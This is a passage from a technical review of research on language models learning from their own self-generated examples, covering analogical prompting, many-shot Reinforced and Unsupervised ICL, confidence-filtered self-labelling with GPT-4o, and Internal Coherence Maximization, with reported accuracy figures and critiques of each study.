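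The order of the text probably explains much of this. Most language models process text from left to right, so what they compute while reading an example can't depend on a question that comes later. In an integrated reply, the example follows the question. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, worked around the same limit by giving the whole prompt twice, so that the model had already read all of it when it reached the second copy. Across seven models, this significantly improved 47 of 70 results and worsened none, while padding the prompt with full stops didn't help. Placing the finished example after the test question in the prompt would separate the effect of order from the effect of having the model write the example in its reply, but Gwak and colleagues don't report such a test.

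Order also complicates their analysis of attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes. Llama 3.1 8B gave more attention to the example in integrated prompting and more to the test question in decoupled prompting. But in both cases, the text that received more attention also came later, so the difference doesn't show that creating the example made it more useful.

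Integrated prompting might also produce better examples. To test this, Gwak and colleagues pasted the examples from GPT-4o's integrated replies into fresh prompts. Accuracy was 52.2% on GSM8K and 33.7% on MATH, which is 2.4 and 4.2 points below integrated prompting. Example quality therefore can't explain the whole gap, but it may explain some of it, since both scores are slightly higher than with the examples GPT-4o wrote for decoupled prompting.

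In the last control, the model also explained why it had created each problem, for instance to illustrate a tricky concept in geometry. If pasted examples did worse only because they lacked this explanation, adding it should have closed the gap. The gap remained. Llama 3.3 70B's score on GSM8K rose from 33.6% to 41.6% with pasted examples and from 35.2% to 45.5% with integrated ones. But pasting in the explanation added 8 points, five times the 1.6-point gap between integrated and decoupled prompting with one example. Text that the model only reads can evidently help a lot if it contains the right things. A note on why a problem resembles the test question may well hint at how to solve it, which helps a model that isn't allowed to show any working.

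### What happens when the model may reason

Gwak and colleagues banned written reasoning in the main runs to separate its effect from that of the examples. The scores are so low because of this ban. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared prompts with and without a chain of thought, and GPT-4o scored 95.8% on GSM8K with reasoning and 58.8% without. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) found that three open-weight models lost 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH when they had to answer directly. Those losses are much larger than the 2.5 to 4.7 points that integrated prompting adds on GSM8K for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

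Most of integrated prompting's advantage over zero-shot prompting disappears when the model uses a chain of thought. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.4% on MATH zero-shot and 76.6% with integrated prompting, a difference of six problems out of about 487. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the gain shrank from 4.0 points without a chain of thought to 0.8 with one. Pasting in an example (decoupled prompting) lowered GPT-4o-mini's score to 72.9%, so integrated prompting still looks better than decoupled prompting for that model, but hardly better than zero-shot.

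The written example probably stands in for part of the forbidden reasoning. In the balls and boxes example, each of 4 balls can go into either of 2 boxes, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways. The same method gives the answer to the original question, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243. Trying a smaller case first is a common way to solve a counting problem. The integrated prompt allows that step and the zero-shot prompt doesn't, even though both forbid showing any working. When the model can write out its reasoning, the extra step adds little.

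A larger comparison on newer models supports this. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) tested eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets. On eight model configurations with no built-in reasoning, analogical prompting beat a direct answer by 4.7 points on average. Telling the model to think step by step gained 4.4 points without the extra text needed to write related problems, and the difference between the two gains wasn't statistically significant.

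### Examples that include worked solutions

The pasted examples in Gwak and colleagues' main runs held only a question and a final answer, so the model had little to learn from. The case against pasting is much weaker when the examples include worked solutions. Yasunaga and colleagues report that generating their examples separately and pasting them into a new prompt performed about as well as writing them in the same reply as the answer. SEC's gains with a chain of thought also came from pasted examples.

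Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, moved worked examples from GPT-3.5's own replies into new prompts. On GSM8K, with examples related to the test question, GPT-3.5 scored 71.5% in the original replies and 71.2% with the new prompts. With random mathematics problems as examples, its score fell more, from 75.1% to 72.0%, so writing the examples in the same reply as the answer may still help somewhat. On MATH, scores for the same method varied by 8 points or more between samples of 500 questions, which is too much to detect an effect of this size.

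Moving the examples also allowed Qin and colleagues to change the answers and keep the questions. For examples related to the test question, the results were:

| Answers in the pasted examples | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 70.0% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3.5's own | 71.2% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4's, mostly correct | 75.2% | 44.4% |

Giving GPT-3.5 answers written by GPT-4 raised its accuracy by 4.0 and 7.4 points, even though GPT-3.5 wrote nothing extra in its reply. This is evidence against the idea that only the act of writing matters, but GPT-4 is a stronger model, so this is not self-generation. With its own answers, GPT-3.5 scored only about a point higher than with random numbers.

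Correctness may also explain why, in the same study, GPT-3.5 did better on GSM8K when Qin and colleagues asked it to recall random biology questions before solving each problem. It scored 75.3%, about 4 points more than with related problems. In a check of 50 related problems and 50 random mathematics problems that GPT-3.5 had written for MATH, 62% of the related problems had correct solutions, compared with 86% of the random ones. Related problems tend to be as hard as the test question, so the model gets more of them wrong. Asking for three related problems instead of five raised GSM8K accuracy from 71.5% to 73.1%, so the fourth and fifth examples don't reliably help. But on five logic and sorting tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, related examples did best on average, with 63.2% compared with 61.7% for biology.

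GPT-3.5 got the highest GSM8K score in the study, 77.9%, with the same five biology examples pasted before every question. It had written the examples in advance, and Qin and colleagues had checked them by hand. That check adds outside knowledge, so the method isn't label-free, but GPT-3.5 did better with these examples than with any it wrote in the same reply as the answer.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that models did better with their own worked solutions in the prompt than with the dataset's solutions, even when some of their own had wrong answers. The advantage was smaller for stronger models, which could make better use of solutions written by someone else.

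## Hundreds or thousands of self-generated examples: Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o

The methods in the previous two sections use at most 16 demonstrations, and usually fewer than ten, but newer models can read far more. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, accepts prompts of more than a million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for thousands of solved examples. Few people want to write thousands of solutions by hand, so researchers used solutions written by the model. In 2024 Agarwal and colleagues proposed two ways to fill such a prompt, Reinforced ICL and Unsupervised ICL. ICL stands for in-context learning, which means learning a task from examples in the prompt.

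### Reinforced ICL and Unsupervised ICL

Reinforced ICL needs questions with known correct final answers, but not worked solutions. The model solves each question zero-shot, writing out its reasoning, and the experimenter puts only the solutions that reach the correct final answer into one long prompt.

Unsupervised ICL needs no key, because the demonstrations have no answers at all. The prompt could look like this:

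```
Here are some problems like the one you will have to solve.

Problem: How many three-digit numbers are divisible by 7?
Problem: A bag holds 4 red and 6 blue balls. What is the chance of drawing two reds?

(several hundred more problems)

Now solve this problem step by step.
Problem: In how many ways can 6 people sit around a round table?
```

A list like this shows the model what kind of problem to expect, but it doesn't pair any question with an answer. In Pan and colleagues' terms, it can help with task recognition but hardly at all with task learning, so the benefit should run out early. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in *MAPLE* with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model in the same series. Adding questions without answers gave small and unstable gains compared with adding labelled examples, both on questions about dates and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice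 questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

Their own method again uses pseudo-labels. It starts from a small labelled set and links each question to the ones most similar to it. A model then labels only the questions connected to the labelled ones by many short chains of links. For each test question, the method picks the most closely connected examples from the combined pool.

### What the answer key adds on Gemini 1.5 Pro

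*From Few to Many* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the key matters by comparing prompts with and without that check. Some of the team had also worked on COSP and USP. They used 16 BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which Gemini 1.5 Pro still had room to improve, with 75 gold-labeled questions per task. Seventy-five questions is a little short of what usually counts as many-shot, but far more than in the earlier experiments.

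| Demonstrations in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 75 questions with gold answers, no reasoning | 74.2% |
| All 75 with the model's reasoning, whether or not it was right | 74.1% |
| All 75 with reasoning the model wrote after seeing the gold answer | 78.7% |
| Only those the model got right, with its reasoning (Reinforced ICL) | 79.6% |

Removing the failed solutions raised accuracy by 5.5 points, even though it made the prompt shorter. Accuracy rose from 39.0% to 55.5% on a task about closing brackets in the right order, and from 61.8% to 80.2% on one about recognising shapes from drawing commands. On the bracket task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a weaker model, got 19.5% with all its solutions in the prompt and 66.8% with only the correct ones.

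However, a solution with a correct final answer can still be a poor example. On film recommendations, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 75.0% with examples that gave only the gold answers and 65.2% with its own correct solutions. On a task of tracking seven objects as people swap them, the scores were 76.0% and 62.3%. Ye and colleagues similarly found that Llama 3 8B did worse with its correctly answered demonstrations than with none.

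### More examples, or a few good ones

Adding more examples affected Gemini 1.5 Pro differently depending on the task. On geometric shapes and on a task about ambiguous pronouns, accuracy kept rising, though unevenly. On logical deduction, it rose, levelled off and then fell. In a later comparison of four tasks, performance rose throughout on one, rose and then flattened on two, and fell on the other. All the demonstrations in the Reinforced ICL prompts had correct final answers, so wrong labels can't have caused those declines.

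Wan and colleagues looked for the cause by estimating how much each example contributes. They measured accuracy with many random subsets of the examples, fitted a statistical model that predicts accuracy from which examples are present, and used it to rank the examples. A few mattered much more than the others. On geometric shapes, about ten of the best examples did at least as well as the 30 worst. On the pronoun task, fewer than 20 of the best did nearly as well as all 42. On the other two tasks, accuracy peaked early when the best examples were added first, and adding the rest lowered it.

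So an ordinary many-shot curve rises partly because a larger random sample is more likely to include the few examples that help most. Once those are included, the curve flattens, or drops if the remaining examples are unhelpful. A peak at 50 examples therefore doesn't mean that the model needed 50.

BRIDGE, a method built on this, alternates between two steps. First, a search procedure tries 32 subsets of the model's correct solutions and keeps one that is accurate and small. Then the model solves all the training questions again with this subset as demonstrations, and the correct solutions become the new pool. Average accuracy on the 16 tasks rose from 79.6% with plain Reinforced ICL to 82.1% after the first selection and 84.6% after the first round of new solutions. A second round raised it to 87.1%, and a third selection lowered it to 86.3%.

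The choice of examples can matter a lot. On the task of tracking seven objects, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 62.3% with all of its correct solutions in the prompt and 95.8% with a selected subset of them.

Without the selection step, solving the questions again with all the correct solutions as demonstrations helped less. Average accuracy reached 81.6% after one round and 82.4% after two. This simpler loop brought no significant gain on MATH or a harder version of GSM8K, or with Gemini 1.5 Flash on BIG-Bench Hard.

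BRIDGE can't be run without an answer key, and it uses the key even more heavily than Reinforced ICL does. In each of the 32 trials in a round, the model answers the training questions again and its answers are graded, so 75 questions require 2,400 graded answers per round.

### Self-labelling with GPT-4o

In *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations*, Gu, Zou and colleagues (2025) used the model's own confidence instead of an answer key. They tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 16 datasets. Five of the datasets test classification, six test translation from English into languages with little written material, such as Bemba and Fijian, and five test reasoning.

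Banking77, one of the classification tasks, consists of customers' messages to a bank, each of which belongs to one of 77 categories. For a task like this, the basic method works as follows:

1. The experimenter writes a prompt with the list of categories and 16 gold-labelled messages.
2. The model reads one unlabelled message, such as "My new card still hasn't come", gives it a category and states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.
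3. The model does the same for every other message in the pool, which holds up to 5,000.
4. The experimenter finds the 90th percentile of the confidence scores and discards every message that scored lower.
5. From the remaining messages, the experimenter draws the number wanted, spread evenly over the predicted categories, and puts them in the prompt with the 16 gold examples.

Drawing examples from across the categories guards against the lopsided prompts that hurt performance so much in Liu's experiments. Translation and one mathematics dataset have no categories, so for these the method draws from clusters of similar inputs, as Auto-CoT does.

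Besides stated confidence, Gu and colleagues measured agreement among ten answers to the same question and the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. For translations, they also had the model translate its output back into English and compared the result with the original. Agreement worked best for classification, where it beat stated confidence on four of five datasets with each model, though the average difference was under two points. Measuring agreement for a full pool takes 50,000 answers. Stated confidence gave the best translations in every language. No measure was clearly ahead on reasoning tasks.

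The method depends on the filter. Without it, the self-labelled examples failed to match the baseline, a prompt with at most 16 gold examples, in 20 of 32 cases (two models on 16 datasets each). With the filter, they beat the baseline on every task except one, where they tied.

### How a top-tenth filter can supply 2,000 examples

Some of the prompts contained 1,000 or 2,000 self-labelled examples, even though a tenth of 5,000 is 500. This is probably because many examples tied at the threshold, and the filter keeps every example at or above it. Ties are common because both of the main confidence measures take few distinct values. Agreement among ten answers can only be a multiple of a tenth, and a model asked for its confidence tends to give round numbers such as 0.9 or 0.95.

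Suppose all ten answers agree on 2,200 of the 5,000 messages. The 90th percentile of the scores is then 1.0, and all 2,200 messages pass. Ties like these could explain the numbers for FewEvent, a task in which the model classifies the event in a sentence as one of 100 types. Its pool held about 4,200 sentences, so keeping only the top 10% would have left about 420, but one experiment had 1,000 available after filtering.

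If so, the filter is much less strict than "the 90th percentile" suggests, and its strictness varies from task to task. To fill a prompt with 2,000 examples from a pool of 5,000, it must keep at least 40% of what the model labelled. It therefore removes low-confidence answers but can't select only the very best.

### Where the curves peak

These numbers of self-labelled examples gave the highest scores, in prompts that also held 16 gold examples. CLINC is a collection of requests to a digital assistant, which the model sorts either by the user's intention or by broad topic.

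| Task | Best number, GPT-4o-mini | Best number, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| FewEvent | 2,000 | 500 |
| CLINC, by intention | 2,000 | 500 |
| CLINC, by topic | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 500 | 100 |
| Translation, six languages | 64–150 | 100–200 |

Gu and colleagues summarise their classification results as peaking between 500 and 1,000 examples. This holds for GPT-4o on every task except financial news. GPT-4o-mini did best with 2,000 examples on three of the five tasks, but that was the most they tried, so its performance on those tasks may not have peaked. GPT-4o never needed more examples than GPT-4o-mini to reach its best classification score, and usually needed fewer.

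The exact positions of the peaks are uncertain. Each classification score comes from 200 test questions, so a score of 75% has a standard error of about 3 points, and each curve comes from a single run. A dip of two or three points after the peak could easily be chance. The researchers tried only six sizes, with none between 100 and 500 or between 1,000 and 2,000. The curves do show that hundreds of self-labelled examples can be useful for classification, where the earlier methods stopped at a handful, and that translation needs fewer.

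The published version of the study, *Many-Shot Scaling of In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Demonstrations* (Gu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious on this point. It replaces the earlier version's "scaling law" with "consistent scaling behaviors", and its abstract drops the statement that more than 1,000 demonstrations are best.

For comparison, the researchers filled the prompt with gold-labelled examples only. On the six datasets they chose for this, both models kept improving past the point where performance with self-labelled examples had peaked. Their headline result, that self-labelled examples outperform gold ones, therefore needs qualifying. Adding 1,000 self-labelled examples to a prompt with 16 gold ones improves performance, but someone who has 1,000 gold labels should use those instead.

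Self-labelled examples still help when more gold examples are available, but less. Across Banking77, FewEvent and Bemba, they improved scores by an average of 10.5% over a baseline of 64 gold examples, and by 4.7% over a baseline of 500. These percentages are relative, so a rise from 50 to 55 counts as 10%. On Bemba, scores tended to fall as the number of self-generated translations grew.

### The test with no gold labels at all

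All the curves above depend on the 16 gold examples, which influence every pseudo-label and also appear in the final prompt. Gu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini without gold examples. The model labelled the pool zero-shot, the filter kept the confident answers, and the final prompt contained only those. The last column below shows results for the method with gold examples included: 16 for the first three tasks, eight for the next two and four for GPQA.

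| Task | Zero-shot | Own labels only | Own labels plus gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 61.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% |
| FewEvent | 56.0% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| Financial news | 91.0% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| Logical deduction | 65.0% | 72.0% | 90.0% |
| Geometric shapes | 56.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| GPQA | 36.4% | 38.4% | 40.4% |

On Banking77, the model gained 16.5 points from its own labels alone. That is 33 more correct answers out of 200, far too many to be due to chance, even though the score is for the best of several prompt sizes. It also did at least as well without the 16 gold examples as with them. The model's own labels may help because many of the 77 categories overlap. For example, messages about a card that hasn't arrived and questions about how long delivery takes belong to different categories, but the category names alone don't make the boundary clear. Hundreds of messages that the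 model can classify easily show what is typical of each category, and the model can compare harder messages with them.

Across all five classification tasks, average accuracy was 70.3% zero-shot, 77.4% with the model's own labels and 79.5% with 16 gold examples added. More than three quarters of the total improvement therefore needed no gold labels.

Among the reasoning tasks, the model's own solutions added 7 points on logical deduction, where it works out the order of seven objects from clues, and including eight gold examples added another 18. The gain on GPQA was two questions out of 99, which is no real evidence that the method helps there. The gain on LiveBench Math, a set of recent competition problems, was 1.1 points, or fewer than two questions out of 150.

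The gains were also small in translation, since a model that knows little of a language such as Tuvan can't learn much from its own translations. The study measures quality with ChrF++, a score out of 100 for how closely the characters and words match a reference translation. Across the six languages, the average rose from 32.6 to 33.9 with the model's own translations, and to 35.7 when 16 gold translations were added.

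Gu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 11.4% across all 16 datasets in this test. About a third of that comes from one task, questions about dates, where the score rose from 40% to 65%. That result is hard to rely on because the method's score on this task appears as 42%, 65% and 79% in different parts of the study. The setup should be the same throughout, since GPT-4o-mini did best on this task with no gold examples. Without this task, the average improvement is 7.9%.

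### The cost of having no answer key

The same study includes Reinforced ICL as an upper limit, since a filter that uses the answer key never lets through a wrong final answer. The results for GPT-4o-mini show how close the confidence filter comes:

| Task | Confidence filter | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| LiveBench Math | 40.8% | 42.6% |
| Logical deduction | 90.0% | 93.0% |
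| Geometric shapes | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Dates | 79.0% | 89.0% |

Using the answer key added 3 points or less on three of the five tasks. On GPQA it added 12 points, which is 12 questions out of 99. Each GPQA score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the size of this gap is uncertain, but it is much larger than any gain from the model's own labels on that dataset.

The wide gap on GPQA makes sense. GPT-4o-mini got 36 of the 99 test questions right zero-shot. If it does about as well on the 99 questions in the pool, about 63 of its solutions there are wrong, and filtering with the answer key removes all of them. The confidence filter can remove them only if the model gives lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones, and on questions this hard it often doesn't. On logical deduction, most of the confident solutions are probably right, so the answer key would remove few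 of them.

Even the 42.4% slightly overstates how well the label-free approach works, because that run started from four gold examples and was the best result among three confidence measures. The version with no gold labels scored 38.4%, 16 questions behind Reinforced ICL.

GPQA and the BIG-Bench Hard tasks are also too small to show much about using hundreds of examples. Setting aside the test questions left a pool of 99 questions for GPQA and 150 for each BIG-Bench Hard task, before any filtering.

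Memory-of-Thought (MoT), a rival method from 2023, also stores the model's own confident solutions, but it has the model choose the most relevant ones for each test question. It scored 44.4% on GPQA, against 42.4% for the simple filter, but was 14 to 21 points behind on LiveBench Math, geometric shapes and dates. Gu and colleagues attribute these weaker results to MoT's less reliable confidence measure and its preference for similar examples over varied ones.

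### IterPSD: labelling in rounds

In the basic method, the model labels the whole pool using the same 16 gold examples. IterPSD (iterative pseudo-demonstration generation) labels the pool in batches, with 500 questions per batch in most of the experiments. It adds the confident answers from each batch to the prompt for the next. When the prompt has more than 1,000 self-labelled examples, the method selects the 1,000 with the highest confidence from everything labelled so far. This is bootstrapping with a filter, but the model labels each question only once.

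The choice of questions for each batch also matters. Some are similar to those already labelled, because the model is expected to answer these more reliably with similar examples in view. The rest are a varied sample from the remaining pool. A mixture of 20% similar and 80% varied questions usually worked best. When every new question resembled the old ones, the examples became too alike and the model's answers became biased. Gu and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, a known problem in training a classifier on its own predictions. They found that at least half of each batch has to be varied to avoid this bias.

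Here are the results for GPT-4o-mini on the classification tasks, with the better of two confidence measures for each method:

| Task | Single pass | IterPSD |
|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| CLINC, harder task | 73.5% | 78.5% |
| CLINC, easier task | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| FewEvent | 69.0% | 73.5% |
| Financial news | 98.0% | 98.5% |

The "up to 6.8%" in the abstract is the relative gain on the harder CLINC task, equal to 5 percentage points, or ten test questions. IterPSD scored higher on all five tasks, so the improvement is probably real, but the margins are within a few points, and the researchers tried several values for each of three settings before choosing the best. On Banking77, IterPSD with 16 gold examples reached 78.0%, the same as the single pass with no gold examples.

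### Do accumulated errors explain the decline?

Gu and colleagues infer that wrong labels build up in the prompt and eventually outweigh the benefit of more examples. Their best evidence is that results kept improving with gold labels in prompts of the same length, so length alone can't explain why the gains stopped for those models and datasets. The filter results also support this inference, since self-labelled examples often did worse than a few gold ones when the doubtful answers were left in.

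But random mistakes should do no more harm in a longer prompt, even though they build up in number. If 5% of the filtered labels are wrong, a prompt with 100 examples has about five mistakes and one with 1,000 has about 50. The share of wrong labels is the same, and earlier work such as *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* relates the damage to the share.

Systematic mistakes, by contrast, may do more harm as examples are added. Suppose GPT-4o-mini always files questions about delivery times under "card arrival". A prompt with 20 examples may show this mistake once, and the model may not pick up on it, but a prompt with 1,000 may show it a dozen times. As in Pan and colleagues' tests with meaningless labels, more consistent examples should make the wrong pairing easier to learn. And as with COSP, a confidence filter won't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

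The filter may also limit the gains even if every example it keeps is correct. It tends to keep questions that the model already finds easy, and the thousandth easy example adds little. Gold-labelled examples also include hard questions, which could be why performance keeps improving as more of them are added.

Correct labels don't always prevent a decline, either. Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance with Reinforced ICL fell on some tasks as examples were added, although every final answer in the examples was right. *AdapShot* (2026) reports similar drops in two small open-weight models given ordinary question–answer pairs. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512 on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 78% with 256 examples and then slowly declined. These models may simply be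 worse than GPT-4o at using a long prompt.

For worked solutions, the link between errors and decline is weaker still. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* tested prompts with up to 128 solutions. Even with correct solutions from the datasets, models not trained for extended reasoning, including Llama 3.3 70B, gave unstable results and often got worse as examples were added. The same kind of model improved steadily on classification tasks. In that study, self-written solutions kept their advantage even when Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B were given only solutions with wrong final answers. A wrong final answer in a worked solution may therefore do much less harm than a wrong label in classification. It still does some harm, to judge by the 5.5 points that Gemini 1.5 Pro gained when its failed solutions were removed.

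The order of the examples also adds noise. When the researchers shuffled the same worked solutions five times, accuracy varied more between orderings as the number of solutions increased. On classification tasks, the variation stayed small. A dip in accuracy at 128 worked solutions in a single run may therefore reflect their order more than their number.

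## Searching for labels that predict one another: Internal Coherence Maximization

The confidence filters used with PaLM and GPT-4o check each self-generated label separately, so they miss the model's confident mistakes. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) instead searches for the set of labels in which the model can best predict each label from all the others. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a paper from an Anthropic-led project. They applied it mainly to Llama 3.1 base models, and the results were close to those from gold labels.

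ICM is for classification. Wen and colleagues turn each task into claims that are either true or false, so a prompt about a school maths problem looks roughly like this:

```
Question: A pack holds 6 eggs. How many eggs are in 4 packs?
Claim: 6 + 4 = 10. The answer is 10.
I think this Claim is
```

The finished labels can be used as demonstrations in a prompt or for fine-tuning, which trains the model further by updating its parameters.

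### Scoring a set of labels

Call the set of labelled claims $D$, with $x_i$ for a claim and $y_i$ for its label. ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled claims as demonstrations, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i))$$

This sum is the mutual predictability of the labels. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and negative otherwise, so a sum closer to 0 means the labels predict one another better. The sum is high when all the labels follow one rule that the model recognises.

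Unfortunately, "everything is true" is also such a rule. ICM therefore counts contradictions as well, in a second term $I(D)$. Two solutions with different final answers can't both be correct, and "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". Checking this requires knowing which claims conflict, but not which of them are true. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability and starts at 50.

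### Four claims and two rival labellings

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims about harmlessness. Labelling A below is theirs, and labelling B is an alternative made up for comparison.

| Claim | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False | False |
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True | True |
| Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code | False | True |
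| Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests | True | False |

Neither labelling contains a contradiction, so $I(D)$ is 0 for both. In A, all four labels fit the ordinary meaning of "harmless", and any three of them make the fourth easy to predict. In B, the first two labels fit that meaning and the last two reverse it. Suppose the model gives each hidden label a probability of 90% in A and 60% in B. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

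- A: 50 × 4 × log 0.9 = −21
- B: 50 × 4 × log 0.6 = −102

So A scores much higher. Reversing all four of A's labels would also give a set that follows a single rule. The model scores A above the reversed set only because it learned in its original training to associate honesty with harmlessness.

Now suppose all four labels are "True" and the model predicts each with 95% probability. Predictability then contributes −10. The formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs twice, which subtracts another 4, so the total is −14, higher than A's. The penalty for contradictions is evidently too small to rule out such a set by itself. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions in the labels, so ICM also repairs them directly.

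### The search, step by step

With two possible labels per claim, 256 claims have $2^{256}$ possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM instead builds up the set one claim at a time:

1. It gives random labels to about eight randomly chosen claims and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks a claim at random, with a strong preference for unlabelled claims that have a logical link to labelled ones. It can also return to a claim that already has a label, which gives it a chance to correct early mistakes.
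3. The model labels the claim, with all the other labelled claims as demonstrations.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, ICM tries every consistent combination of labels for the two claims and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. ICM compares the score of the changed set with the old score and decides whether to keep the change.

In one of the paper's examples, the set already contains "5 + 5 = 8", wrongly labelled "True", when the model labels "5 + 5 = 10" as "True". These labels conflict, and ICM changes the old one to "False" because that fits better with a third claim in the set, "3 + 4 = 7". If ICM decided whether to keep the new label before making this repair, it might reject a correct label for contradicting a wrong one.

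ICM always keeps a change that raises the score. It keeps a change that lowers the score with probability $\exp(\Delta/T)$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in score and $T$ is a temperature, equal to $10/(1 + 0.99 \log n)$ at step $n$. A change that lowers the score by 5 points therefore has a 61% chance of being kept at step 1, 6% at step 100 and 2% at step 1,000. This is a form of simulated annealing, a search technique that accepts some harmful changes early on so that it doesn't get stuck at a local optimum.

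Adding a claim usually lowers the score because it adds another negative term to $P(D)$. When $\alpha$ is 50, a new label to which the model gives 90% probability lowers the score by about 5 points, unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. A large $\alpha$ can therefore make the search reject too many labels. When that happened, Wen and colleagues reduced $\alpha$ to 20 or 30, based on the speed of the search rather than on labelled data.

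### Why the search starts with eight random labels

Starting with no labels left accuracy near chance. The first answers are then zero-shot, and these base models' zero-shot answers were often little better than guesses. Eight randomly labeled claims at least show the model the format and the subject, as in Min and colleagues' random-label experiment.

The search got stuck when it started with random labels on every claim. About half the labels in the prompt are then wrong, and ICM changes only one claim or one contradictory pair at a time. When it corrects a label, the rest of the prompt is still noise, so the correct label is hardly easier to predict than the wrong one, and the score barely favors the correction. When the search starts with only eight random labels, each correct label the model adds noticeably raises the share of correct labels in the prompt.

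The search also often got stuck when it started with zero-shot answers to every claim. Those answers may contain mistakes that follow a pattern and so support one another.

The quality of the eight labels matters less than their number. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, random labels gave about the same average accuracy as eight gold ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

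### Results from fine-tuning

Wen and colleagues used three main tasks. In GSM8K verification and TruthfulQA, the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question from the dataset is correct. In Alpaca, it decides which of two replies to a user is more helpful and harmless. Each training set had between 2,000 and 2,600 examples. After fine-tuning, the base models scored as follows:

| Task | Model | Trained on outside labels | Trained on ICM labels |
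|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% (gold) | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 92.0% (gold) | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | Llama 3.1 70B | 65.5% (human) | 68.0% |

On the first two tasks, ICM was 1.1 points behind gold labels, which is about as much as the scores varied between runs. On Alpaca it was 2.5 points ahead of the outside labels, but each of those came from one crowdworker, while the labels used for grading came from a majority vote of four people. So ICM did better than noisy human labels on Alpaca, but the experiment doesn't show how it would compare with good ones there.

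Logical consistency alone doesn't produce these scores. Contrast-Consistent Search, a 2022 method, looks for a direction inside the model that separates contradictory statements. It reached 67% on GSM8K verification, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, even though Wen and colleagues reported its best result across the model's layers.

The TruthfulQA result is harder to interpret because the consistency rule for that dataset relied on gold labels. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the biggest European city that isn't a capital. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule forces them to share a label. If the model knows that one of them is wrong, the rule gives it the correct labels for the other three. This probably doesn't explain most of the result, because accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the rule.

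### Results from prompting

For the prompting experiments, Wen and colleagues used as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt, which was 160 for Alpaca. Zero-shot accuracy was 48% on GSM8K verification, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. With ICM labels, the models did about as well as with gold labels on the first two tasks, and better than commercial chat models did zero-shot. On TruthfulQA, the 8B model fell moderately short of its score with gold labels, while the 70B model roughly matched its own. Because the prompts were always full, these results don't show whether 20 demonstrations would have worked as well as 160.

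The zero-shot scores may also be too low. Shrivastava and colleagues noticed that the prompts ended with a space. Llama models normally treat a space as the beginning of the next word, so text that ends in a space usually continues with a number. Given "The capital of France is" plus a space, the model wrote about a distance in kilometres instead of naming Paris. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little, and improved accuracy with randomly labelled demonstrations by more. Some of ICM's apparent gain may therefore come from the space lowering the baseline scores.

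### Predicting an author's gender and training an assistant

Wen and colleagues also wanted a task on which models do much better than people. They used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Five annotators got 60% right on 100 test pairs. Llama got 80% with ICM labels, the same as with gold labels. It did worse with demonstrations labelled by the annotators.

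The human figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 20-point difference is too large to be sampling noise. The model can outperform the annotators, but it may not have needed ICM to do so, since Shrivastava and colleagues got 75% zero-shot.

In a larger experiment, the team trained a chat assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then trained a reward model on those labels to score replies. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to get high scores. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code.

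This experiment used a different version of ICM because examples in production data are too long to fit together in a prompt. This version fine-tunes the model on most of the labels and has it relabel the rest, instead of showing it the other labels in the prompt. It also starts from zero-shot labels for the whole dataset, and the original search often got stuck when it started that way. The assistant's results therefore provide little evidence about self-generated demonstrations.

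### Where the accuracy comes from

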